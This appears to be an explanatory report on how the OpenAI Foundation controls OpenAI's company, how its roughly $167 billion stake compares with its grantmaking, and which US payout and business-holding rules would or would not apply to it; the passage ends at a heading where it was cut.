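# How foundations that control AI companies spend their money: payout, grantmaking and governance

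## What does it mean for a foundation to control an AI company?

A foundation controls a company when it has enough votes to choose the company's board. A few charitable bodies have that power over developers of advanced AI. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation (legally OpenAI, Inc.), a Delaware nonprofit that controls the business behind ChatGPT and is, on paper, the richest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times on a tax filing, puts the Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of them an interest in OpenAI itself. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year.

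### Votes and value

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. They elect the directors and receive the money when the company distributes profits or a buyer acquires it. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It can earn a surplus and pay salaries, but it can't distribute the surplus as profit, because the money has to serve the purpose stated in its founding documents. A board of directors runs it, and at OpenAI, as at many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their successors.

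A foundation has no owners to hold its directors to its purpose, so US states give much of that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A nonprofit may own a business, usually to raise capital, because a for-profit subsidiary can sell shares and a charity cannot. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes what US tax law requires in return. When a hospital charity called St. David's put all its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit firm, a federal appeals court said in 2003 that it would presume the partnership served the charitable purpose if the charity kept control. Control is therefore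 part of what lets a charity keep its tax exemption while investors put money into its work. The charity's directors still owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose when they vote on the subsidiary's affairs.

A share of stock normally carries both a vote and a claim on the company's value, but a company can issue one class of stock with the right to elect directors and another that mainly entitles its holders to profits. When OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, the software firm Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Despite its slightly smaller stake, the Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time, through special voting rights attached to its Class N shares.

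### Counting charitable money

Announcements about giving use several terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a Lakeside Foundation owns shares worth $980 million and has $20 million in the bank. Its endowment, the assets it holds to pay for its work over time, is $1 billion. In January the board makes a pledge, publicly promising to spend $100 million on malaria, but no particular recipient can claim any of it yet. In May the board makes an award by approving $30 million for a named university, payable over three years. In December Lakeside makes the first disbursement of that award, sending the university $10 million.

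The payout rate is a year's charitable spending divided by the value of the assets. Lakeside's rate is 1% if one divides disbursements by the January endowment, and 3% if one uses awards instead. If the shares double during the year, disbursements are about 0.5% of the December value. All three figures are accurate, so a payout rate means little unless one knows which spending and valuation it is based on.

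The Foundation's recent figures show the same gap between grants approved and money paid. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research laboratory that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said its backers, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. But OpenAI (2024) later reported that the nonprofit had received only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from cloud providers.

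By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. Donors were not going to give that much, so the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, with an unusual limit on what investors could earn. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, expected lower multiples for later ones, and assigned everything above the caps to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach its cap after returning $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

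The new arm was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money. The general partner was a small company wholly owned by the nonprofit, and the limited partners were investors and employees. The paperwork said the business might never make a profit and had no duty to try. The operating agreement of a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft took a stake, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

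So the nonprofit had full control but only a share of the value. Aprill and colleagues inferred from a tax return that its interest in the main operating subsidiary was 50% or less, because OpenAI had reported that the subsidiary fell outside a tax definition of "controlled" that depends on ownership. Press reports in 2023 put the stake at about 2%, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, repeats that figure. The nonprofit also had the right to all profits above the caps, which would be worth a vast amount if OpenAI became one of the most profitable enterprises in history and nothing otherwise. In the meantime, it had very little to give away, entering 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

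In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to quit, Microsoft moved to hire him, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. Legal scholars disagree about what went wrong. Aprill and colleagues think the directors were probably doing their job, since they believed that Altman's lack of openness kept them from supervising him. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that a board answerable to nobody nearly destroyed the investors' money and also damaged its own cause, because some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to found potential competitors. On either account, the legal right to remove the chief executive gave the directors much less control once the staff and a major investor were ready to leave with him.

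Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that news of Altman's wish to end the nonprofit board's control came out in September 2024. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, and OpenAI published its plan that December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. (Delaware first allowed the form in 2013, according to Fortune (2025).) This corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity.

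The plan would have reversed the 2019 arrangement, which gave the nonprofit full control and hardly any money. The nonprofit would have held a stake that press reports put at around $30 billion, but it would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain points out that an attorney general's authority over charities would no longer have extended to the business, because the charity would no longer have been running it.

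In May 2025, after talks with Jennings and with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the revised plan in OpenAI (2025), the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder, but the profit caps would still be removed. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* disputes this explanation, arguing that the caps only limit returns if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors had little reason to oppose them unless they thought it might. That is a fair inference about motive, though investors can also dislike an unusual security because it is hard to price and resell.

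The deal, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, closed on October 28, 2025. It turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group (from here on, the company) and gave every investor ordinary stock. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and it also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares later, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain says that outsiders cannot tell whether this was a good trade for the claim on profits above the caps, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of either the caps or the warrant.

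The nonprofit has less control than it had before. It used to manage the business through the general partner. Now it chooses the people who manage it, and on most questions they must weigh shareholders' interests along with the mission. But as a condition of allowing the deal, Jennings required the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. She also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, under the Foundation. Not For Private Gain calls the result "a significant downgrade" from the old structure but a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, and both judgments seem right.

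### Two jobs

The Foundation still oversees the company. It appoints and removes the company's directors and decides, through the committee, whether its models are safe enough to release. Its new job is to give away money on a large scale. On the day the deal closed, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning practical defences against the risks of AI. This was a pledge, as defined above, and it had no timetable. The Foundation began hiring for the work in 2026. OpenAI announced a chief financial officer, a director of operations, and a head of civil-society and philanthropic work, Anna Makanju, previously the company's vice president of global impact.

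Taylor presents the two jobs as complementary because the better the company does, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more the Foundation can give. This holds as long as commercial success and the mission don't conflict. The committee has the power to stop a release for cases where they do, but using it could shrink the Foundation's endowment. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant in particular, which rewards tenfold growth within a fixed period, gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might be better off with caution.

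When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Jennings required a second director who isn't on the company's board within a year. Judith Bell, an executive at a San Francisco foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that this overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making."

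### Which bodies fit the description

Very few organisations look like the OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter searched for companies that take money from profit-seeking investors but let self-appointed people override those investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with the investors' interests. They found three: OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's while the consumer-goods group Unilever owned it.

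Anthropic's version is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has votes in choosing the company's board. The trust has no endowment and so nothing to pay out, but it is relevant here as a different way of arranging control. Its control is weaker than the Foundation's, because a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove the trustees' power, under terms that Anthropic has not fully published.

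The Mozilla Foundation owns a much smaller technology business, the maker of the Firefox web browser. It holds all the voting rights and all the economic value, so it has no outside investors to override. Scholars call a foundation that owns a controlling stake in an operating business an industrial foundation, and the form is common in Denmark and Germany.

Some foundation-controlled companies have outside investors, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the American chocolate maker Hershey. Fried and Reiter see no severe conflict in these cases, because the missions of the controlling foundation and trust are compatible with shareholders' interests. A charity that funds its grants from dividends has good reason to want the company to be profitable. The OpenAI Foundation also needs money for its grants, but its directors may have to block a product that would earn that money.

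## How large is the gap between the Foundation's assets and its giving?

The Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and granted about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.025% of those assets. This ratio is a poor guide to how the Foundation gives, because nearly all of the assets arrived in about the last nine weeks of the year. Based on 2026 figures, which are more useful, annual giving is between 0.2% and 1% of assets, depending mainly on whether one counts money paid or grants approved.

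| Year | Assets at year end | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $22.7 million | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | $14.7 million | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | about $167 billion | about $41 million |
| 2026, to early December | close to $200 billion (September estimate) | $1 billion approved, several hundred million dollars paid |

### A small charity until late 2025

In 2018, the nonprofit spent about $51 million, more than it granted in 2025. It still ran OpenAI's research laboratory then, and most of the money paid for that research rather than grants. The for-profit arm took over most of the work the following year, and the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million.

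By 2024 the nonprofit had one employee, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form US charities use to report their finances each year. Grants made up 98% of its $7.8 million in expenses. Its income was only $691,000, almost all from investments, with $4,433 from donors, so it was drawing down its savings. At the start of 2025 it had about $14 million left after debts, which two more years like 2024 would have used up.

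The nonprofit's $7.6 million in grants in 2024 equaled a third of the assets it held that January. OpenAI entered nothing on the form's lines for investments, so those assets don't include the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI's business. That interest was potentially very valuable but had not yet been converted into shares with a price. Press reports on the December 2024 restructuring plan put the stake that the nonprofit would receive at around $30 billion. The 2024 grants were 0.025% of that amount, which happens to match the headline ratio for 2025.

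### What the $167 billion consists of

The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion when the recapitalization closed in October 2025. The tax filing that the New York Times obtained gives $167 billion for the end of December, which is more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation holds, according to 凤凰网. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks that total into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to OpenAI shares. Most of the $37 billion increase comes from including these rights, which the October figure left out. The equity itself grew by about $10 billion.

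The rights appear to be the 15-year warrant from the recapitalization. Estimating the warrant's present value means guessing how likely the share price is to rise tenfold, as the warrant requires, and what the extra shares would then be worth. The Foundation can't use the warrant to pay for grants this decade, and the warrant may never be worth anything. There is a good case for excluding the $26.8 billion from estimates of how much the Foundation could give now.

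The equity figure is also an estimate, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion in September. Its value could fall as well as rise. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A stock market listing would replace the estimates with a market price. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), but it hasn't settled on a date.

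### Why the 2025 ratio misleads

Nearly all of the $41 million went out in a single round. On December 3, 2025, OpenAI announced $40.5 million for 208 community organisations in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called it OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then, but a small fraction of the Foundation's new wealth. The Foundation's other grants that year totalled about half a million dollars.

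The Foundation held its shares and warrant for only 65 days of the year, which can be corrected for by averaging its assets over all 365. If the shares and warrant were worth about $150 billion during those 65 days, midway between the October and December figures, the Foundation's assets averaged about $27 billion for the year. The $41 million it gave is 0.15% of that, which is six times the uncorrected ratio but about a thirtieth of the roughly 5% that US law requires private foundations to pay out each year. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that this rule doesn't bind the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity.

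Even the corrected ratio is a poor guide to how the Foundation uses its wealth, because the nonprofit set the size of the People-First AI Fund before it had any shares. It launched the fund with $50 million in September 2025, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), which was a big commitment for a charity that had $14 million in cash in January. The December round alone was almost three times that amount, so new money must have come in before the charity could pay all of those grants. 2025 is best read as the Foundation's last year as a small charity, with a very large asset added near the end.

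### The $25 billion and the $1 billion

The Foundation has made two large, overlapping public pledges since the recapitalization. The first, which Taylor announced in October 2025, is $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. Just over a month later, the Foundation still hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits under new foundation*.

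The second pledge came in March 2026, when Taylor wrote in an OpenAI update that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. The money would go to life sciences, AI resilience, jobs and the economy, and community programmes. The year runs to March 2027, though some people have taken the pledge as a goal for calendar 2026.

The $1 billion includes "early investments" toward the $25 billion, so adding the two together would count some money twice. Only part of the $1 billion counts toward the larger pledge, because the original announcement didn't cover jobs or community programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would therefore take more than 25 years.

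The larger pledge is also shrinking relative to the Foundation's wealth. It was 19% of the $130 billion stake when Taylor announced it, 15% of the $167 billion reported for the end of the year, and 12.5% of the $200 billion estimated in September 2026. If the board had promised 19% of the stake, the pledge would have grown to about $38 billion. Taylor called the $25 billion an initial commitment, so the board may add to it.

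Not For Private Gain compares the $1 billion with what a private foundation of the same size would legally have to pay out, which is 5 percent of $200 billion, or $10 billion a year, ten times the pledge. Its members are concerned about the pace of both hiring and grantmaking, and note that the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The late hiring supports their complaint, but it also partly explains the low spending, because a charity with almost no staff would have struggled to choose good recipients for $10 billion in its first year. Still, the board could have started recruiting sooner. It had known since at least May 2025, when OpenAI revised its restructuring plan, that the nonprofit would become a large shareholder.

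### Approved or paid?

The Foundation's giving increased sharply once it had staff. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months, about 24 times the total for 2025. This includes $9.5 million that the Foundation announced in June to complete the first People-First AI Fund. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. A second community fund followed in October, with $50 million for 163 nonprofits, according to *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). These three come to about $185 million, a little under a fifth of the $1 billion.

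Whether the Foundation has kept its March promise to invest $1 billion depends on whether "invest" means approving grants or paying them. It had approved $1 billion in grants more than three months before the deadline, but had paid out only several hundred million dollars by early December.

The table below works out the main ratios. "Several hundred million" isn't a precise number, so $500 million stands in for it here.

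| | Share of $140.2 billion (equity, end of 2025) | Share of $167 billion (equity and share rights, end of 2025) | Share of $200 billion (September 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million paid | 0.36% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| $1 billion approved | 0.71% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| $25 billion pledged | 17.8% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The choice of valuation changes the size of the gap by less than half, but whether giving is measured by payments, approvals or pledges can change it fiftyfold. A pledge is the weakest measure because the board can take as long as it likes to fulfil it. Payments are the strictest measure and show what recipients have to spend. But they understate a new foundation's activity because they leave out the later instalments of its first multi-year grants.

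For 2026, the fairest single measure of the Foundation's giving is probably the value of grants approved divided by the value of its equity at the start of the year. A board plans its giving around what it already has, so a surge in the share price in August shouldn't make its spring decisions look ungenerous. In eight months, the Foundation approved grants worth about 0.7% of that equity. At that pace, it would approve $1.5 billion over a full year, or about 1.1%.

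This choice makes the gap look smaller, because it counts grants the Foundation has promised but not yet paid and leaves out the warrant and the growth of the stake during 2026. Payments should become the main measure in a few years, when the first multi-year grants have ended and payments ought to roughly match approvals. Even by the current measure, the Foundation would have to give about $7 billion a year to reach 5% of its equity, nearly five times its recent annual pace. It might have trouble raising that much cash, because almost everything it owns is stock in one private company.

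The gap in dollars is widening as well. The Foundation's assets grew by about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 if the September estimate of $200 billion includes the warrant, or by about $60 billion if it covers only the equity. The grants approved by December equal 2% to 3% of that paper gain. At the current rate of giving, the Foundation's wealth will keep growing unless OpenAI's share price stops rising.

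## What does the law require such a foundation to spend?

No US law sets a minimum for what the OpenAI Foundation must give each year. A private foundation with $167 billion in assets that count toward the payout requirement would have to give roughly $8.2 billion to $8.4 billion for a full year, and would normally have to give up most of its votes in OpenAI. Neither rule applies to the Foundation because it is a public charity, a status that depends on where its income comes from, not how much it owns. Its directors must still pursue its charitable purpose, but the law doesn't specify how much they must spend or by when.

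### The problems Congress saw in 1969

A donor to a charity can usually deduct the gift from that year's taxable income. The public loses tax revenue right away but benefits only when the charity spends the money. The Treasury called this problem "Delay in Benefit to Charity", according to an IRS training text. Some foundations held assets that produced little income, and others let their income pile up.

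Before 1970, federal law barred charities from accumulating income unreasonably, but the ban was "vague and unenforceable," according to O'Reilly's tax handbook chapter *Minimum Distribution Requirements*. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 replaced the ban with a calculated payout, but only for private foundations. At first they had to distribute their actual income or a minimum return on their assets, whichever was larger. Since 1982 they have had to distribute only the minimum return.

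According to another IRS text, Congress also worried about business owners who moved their shares into a foundation and kept controlling the company through it. The two problems could make each other worse, because a foundation run by the company's managers had little reason to press the company for dividends.

The worry about delay applies only partly to OpenAI. Its donors gave $137 million in cash, so their deductions were tiny compared with the Foundation's $167 billion, nearly all of which came from growth in the value of the business. But charities are generally exempt from tax on investment gains too, so when the Foundation sells shares, the public will forgo the tax an ordinary investor would owe.

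### How the 5% rule works

The payout rule is in section 4942 of the U.S. tax code, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. The required payout is based on the market value of a private foundation's assets, minus any debt it took on to buy them. The foundation leaves out assets it uses directly for charitable work, such as its offices or paintings on public display, but it must count shares held as an investment, even if every dollar of dividends goes to charity. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computation of undistributed income*, also let it leave out a cash reserve for running costs, normally 1.5% of its assets, and any pledge a donor has made but not yet paid.

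The foundation values exchange-traded shares by averaging their monthly prices. It values unlisted shares once a year, and its own employees may do this using commonly accepted methods, which leaves some room for judgment with a company like OpenAI. A foundation can claim a discount if it shows it couldn't sell a large or closely held block at full price within a reasonable time, but according to the IRS's *Valuation of assets*, such discounts can't total more than 10%. A foundation that sets the value too low through an honest and reasonable mistake can avoid the penalty by making up the shortfall in its payout.

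The foundation must spend 5% of the resulting total, less certain taxes. The main one is a 1.39% tax on net investment income, set by the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income*.

Grants to public charities count toward the 5%, as do reasonable administrative costs and the price of buildings or equipment for charitable use. Grants to an organisation that the foundation controls, or to most other private foundations, generally count only if the recipient spends the money on charitable work by the end of the following year. This stops a foundation from meeting the requirement by moving money between related accounts.

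A public pledge doesn't count either, nor does the unpaid part of an award. The one exception is a set-aside, which lets a foundation count the whole amount for a specific project in the year it reserves the money. The foundation must satisfy the IRS that it will pay the money within five years and that the project meets certain other conditions. Some new foundations that use set-asides can also increase their payments gradually. Over their first four years, they must actually pay out a total of at least 20% of the first year's required amount, plus 40% of the second year's, 60% of the third year's and 80% of the fourth year's.

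The deadline is the end of the following year, so the amount for 2026 would be due by December 31, 2027. A foundation that misses it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and the IRS can charge this again for each additional year of delay. Paying the tax doesn't cancel the obligation to distribute the money. A foundation that still hasn't distributed it after the IRS intervenes owes a second tax of 100% of what remains. If a foundation gives more than the minimum, it can use the excess to reduce what it owes in later years.

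### The bill on $167 billion

The table applies these rules to the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, as if it had been a private foundation and had held them for a full year.

| Assumption | Countable assets | Amount owed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| All $167 billion counts | $167.0 billion | $8.35 billion |
| After the 1.5% cash reserve | $164.5 billion | $8.22 billion |
| After the reserve and the largest possible discount | $148.0 billion | $7.40 billion |
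| Equity only, without the warrant, after the reserve | $138.1 billion | $6.90 billion |

Selling shares to raise the money would slightly reduce the amount the Foundation must pay out, because it could subtract the tax on its gains. If it sold $8.2 billion of stock and nearly all of that was gain, the 1.39% tax would come to about $115 million.

The last row matters because the Foundation can't yet turn its warrant into shares. The regulations exclude "future interests", but their examples are remainders, meaning property that passes to the foundation only after someone else's rights in it end. A warrant is more like an option, which its holder already owns and can put a price on, so it would probably count.

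If a foundation owed $8.22 billion and paid only $1 billion by the deadline, the first penalty would be about $2.2 billion, and it would still have to distribute the other $7.2 billion. The required payout for 2025 would have been much smaller, because the regulations count an asset only for the part of the year in which a foundation holds it. The Foundation held its new shares and warrant for 65 days that year, so it would have had to distribute nearly $1.5 billion by the end of 2026, more than it had paid out by early December.

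All of these figures treat the OpenAI shares as an investment. This is debatable because a private foundation can exclude its interest in a "functionally related business", one whose activities serve the charitable purpose apart from any money they bring in, from the assets that determine its payout. In its return for 2024, OpenAI described every related organisation as legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and listed the company's research and a free AI model among the nonprofit's accomplishments. If the IRS treated the whole business as functionally related, the countable assets and the required payout would both fall to almost nothing.

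The argument is weaker than before the recapitalization because the Foundation now owns ordinary equity and relies on it to fund its grants. Under the regulations, stock that a foundation holds for income or investment is included in the assets used to calculate its required payout. How an asset is used is a question of fact, and if it has both investment and charitable uses, the regulations normally require splitting its value between them. Still, a private foundation with a stake like this would have a strong reason to argue for exclusion, since the answer would change its required payout by several billion dollars a year.

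### The limit on owning a business

Section 4943 would be a bigger problem for a private foundation. The IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* explains that a foundation and its insiders, whom the tax code calls disqualified persons, may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Insiders include major donors, the foundation's managers and their families. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a foundation holds 20% of a company but may keep only 11% because of its insiders' shares, so the other 9% is excess.

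The Foundation would exceed the limit by more than its 26% stake suggests. The rule normally measures voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors through its Class N shares, so its holding would be close to 100%. The limit rises to 35% when unrelated people have effective control of a company, but that wouldn't apply to the Foundation because it chooses the whole board.

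A foundation over the limit owes 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still holds the excess when the period allowed by law ends. Foundations usually have five years to dispose of shares they receive as a gift or bequest, and the IRS can grant five more for large or complicated holdings. The IRS's *IRC Section 4943(c)(7), Extension of period to dispose of certain assets* describes a foundation that got the extra time after it couldn't sell in a weak property market. Foundations that already owned businesses in 1969 had ten years or more. In the early 1980s the IRS still counted section 4943 among the least applied of the foundation taxes, largely because of these grace periods.

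In 2018 Congress added an exception for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation may now own an entire business if it holds all of the voting stock and did not buy it. The business must give all its profits to charity, and most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the business. Bloomberg Tax's *Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule* argues that these conditions suit Newman's Own but may be impossible for other foundations. OpenAI has outside shareholders and two nearly identical boards, so it would fail at least two of the conditions.

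Reclassifying the Foundation as a private foundation would require it to give more, but it would also lose control of OpenAI unless an exception applied. Its main argument for one would again be that OpenAI is a functionally related business, since section 4943 doesn't limit holdings in such businesses. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises the pace of the Foundation's giving, regards overseeing OpenAI as the Foundation's most important function.

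### Why the Foundation is a public charity

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had chosen a public charity as the most effective way to pursue their mission. The word "Foundation" in the nonprofit's new name does not affect its tax status. US law presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify for an exception because of what they do. Other charities can qualify by supporting an existing public charity or by getting enough of their income from the public.

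OpenAI's return for 2024 relies on the public support test, which compares donations from the public with total support over five years. Total support is mainly donations plus investment income such as interest and dividends. A charity passes if the public share is at least one third. It can also pass with as little as 10% if other facts, such as continuing efforts to raise money from the public, show that it is publicly supported.

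From 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit reported $7.69 million in public donations out of $8.87 million in total support, or 86.75%. Nearly all of the donations came in 2020 ($2.7 million) and 2023 ($5.0 million). The test normally counts each donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of total support, about $177,000 here, but gifts from other public charities count in full. OpenAI reported no donations above that limit, so the $5.0 million either came from at least 29 donors or came partly through other public charities.

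Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA, disagrees with commentators who speculated after the recapitalization that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. The New York Times also reported in December 2026, as quoted by Slashdot, that the Foundation "is not private".

### Could the stake endanger that status?

Owning $167 billion of stock doesn't affect the public support test, because the test measures money coming in. Neither a rise in the share price nor profit from selling shares counts as support. A charity could own the most valuable company in the world and still pass with a few million dollars in donations, as long as it received very little interest or dividends. This favours Aprill's conclusion.

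The Foundation could fail the public support tests after it turns shares into cash. If it kept $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years. To meet the one-third test, it would need $100 million in public donations over the same period, and even the 10% test would require about $22 million. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433. A large dividend from OpenAI would raise the requirement further, with $1 billion in dividends requiring $500 million in public donations.

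A large gift can also lower the public support ratio. If the company had given the nonprofit $50 million in 2025 as an ordinary donation, all of it would have counted toward total support but only about $1.1 million as public support. The five-year ratio would have fallen to about 11%, which fails the one-third test and barely clears the 10% threshold. The Foundation could avoid this if the gift qualified as an "unusual grant", which a charity can leave out of the calculation.

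A failing year doesn't end the status immediately, because a charity can rely on the previous year's ratio. The 86.75% for 2024 therefore also covers 2025. The test will be harder to pass in 2028, when the $5.0 million from 2023 drops out of the five-year window and the Foundation may be holding far more cash. It could respond by seeking more public donations or by spending the proceeds of share sales quickly. In the second case, a test with no payout requirement would, oddly, have encouraged faster giving.

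If the Foundation lost its status, it might avoid the 5% rule by becoming an operating foundation, a private foundation that mainly runs its own programmes. An operating foundation must spend most of its income, or most of the 5% minimum if that is smaller, directly on its own work. That could be a small sum for a foundation whose main asset pays no dividends. But grants to other organisations generally don't count as its own work, and most of the Foundation's spending is on grants.

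Whether the Foundation should be exempt from a payout rule is a separate dispute. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that a $130 billion nonprofit with no obligation to distribute its resources "deserves everyone's attention". Congress could require a minimum payout without reclassifying the Foundation as a private foundation. Some organisations that qualify as public charities because they support other charities already have a distribution requirement, and medical research organisations such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute must meet their own spending test. A similar rule for public charities with very large investments would meet Howard's objection without changing who controls OpenAI.

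### The duties that remain

A public charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. The Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which doesn't necessarily require grants. Its directors can argue that overseeing OpenAI is itself charitable work, so the Foundation can serve its purpose even in a year when it makes few grants. Taylor testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If grantmaking is the Foundation's main work, the directors will find it harder to defend holding back grants.

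The IRS also has a general standard for charities with large resources. A 1964 ruling allowed a charity funded by commercial rents to keep its exemption because its charitable programme was "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources. This standard is the closest federal law comes to requiring public charities to spend. But the ruling sets no percentage, and a charity whose wealth is mostly unlisted stock can argue that its usable resources are much smaller than the total on its balance sheet.

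Directors owe the charity duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and make reasonable decisions, and courts usually defer to choices they make in good faith. A board that spends slowly can cite the need to hire staff, the difficulty of selling shares, or an expectation that the shares will be worth more later. These reasons would be hard to challenge in court. Directors would be much more exposed to legal challenge if they delayed grants to protect the company's share price or their own interests, because that would breach their duty of loyalty.

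Would-be recipients generally can't sue a charity for giving too little. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who can ask a court to remove directors or protect charitable assets. Aprill and Chan Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that state and federal regulators have depleted budgets and would find it hard to intervene effectively. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI in 2025, but the commitments they obtained include no minimum payout.

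These general duties have rarely, if ever, forced a US public charity to spend faster just because it was giving too slowly. The closest well-known case is the Bishop Estate in Hawaii, a multibillion-dollar trust that has no 5% requirement because it operates the Kamehameha Schools. In the 1990s a court-appointed reviewer criticised its trustees for adding income to the trust's capital instead of spending it on education. Hawaii's attorney general and the IRS were also pursuing more serious complaints about self-dealing and mismanagement. All five trustees had left by the end of 1999, and the estate then adopted a formal spending policy. Its founder's will had told the trustees to spend the income on the schools, which gave the critics a definite instruction to enforce. OpenAI's statement of purpose is broad, so a court would find it much harder to enforce in this way.

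## How can shares in an AI company be turned into grants?

Selling some of the shares is the most practical way to fund grants. The Foundation would have to sell about 0.5% of its stake each year to pay out $1 billion. It could do this without losing its power to appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from its Class N shares. The Foundation has not disclosed how it raised the cash for its 2026 grants.

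### Why the stake isn't a budget

Grant recipients need money for salaries and equipment, but the Foundation mostly owns shares. Estimates of their value are based on the price investors paid in the company's latest deal. OpenAI's last confirmed funding round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Allocations (2026), a firm that sets up vehicles for investing in private companies. The investors bought about 14% of the company, and the price they paid was used to value the other 86%. Nobody knows what price the Foundation would get if it tried to sell its whole stake.

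But the Foundation needs to sell only some of its shares. Investors who put $122 billion into one funding round could probably find $1 billion, or even $10 billion, for them. The harder problems are getting permission to sell, deciding when to sell, and competing with the company for the same investors' money.

### What new funding does to the stake

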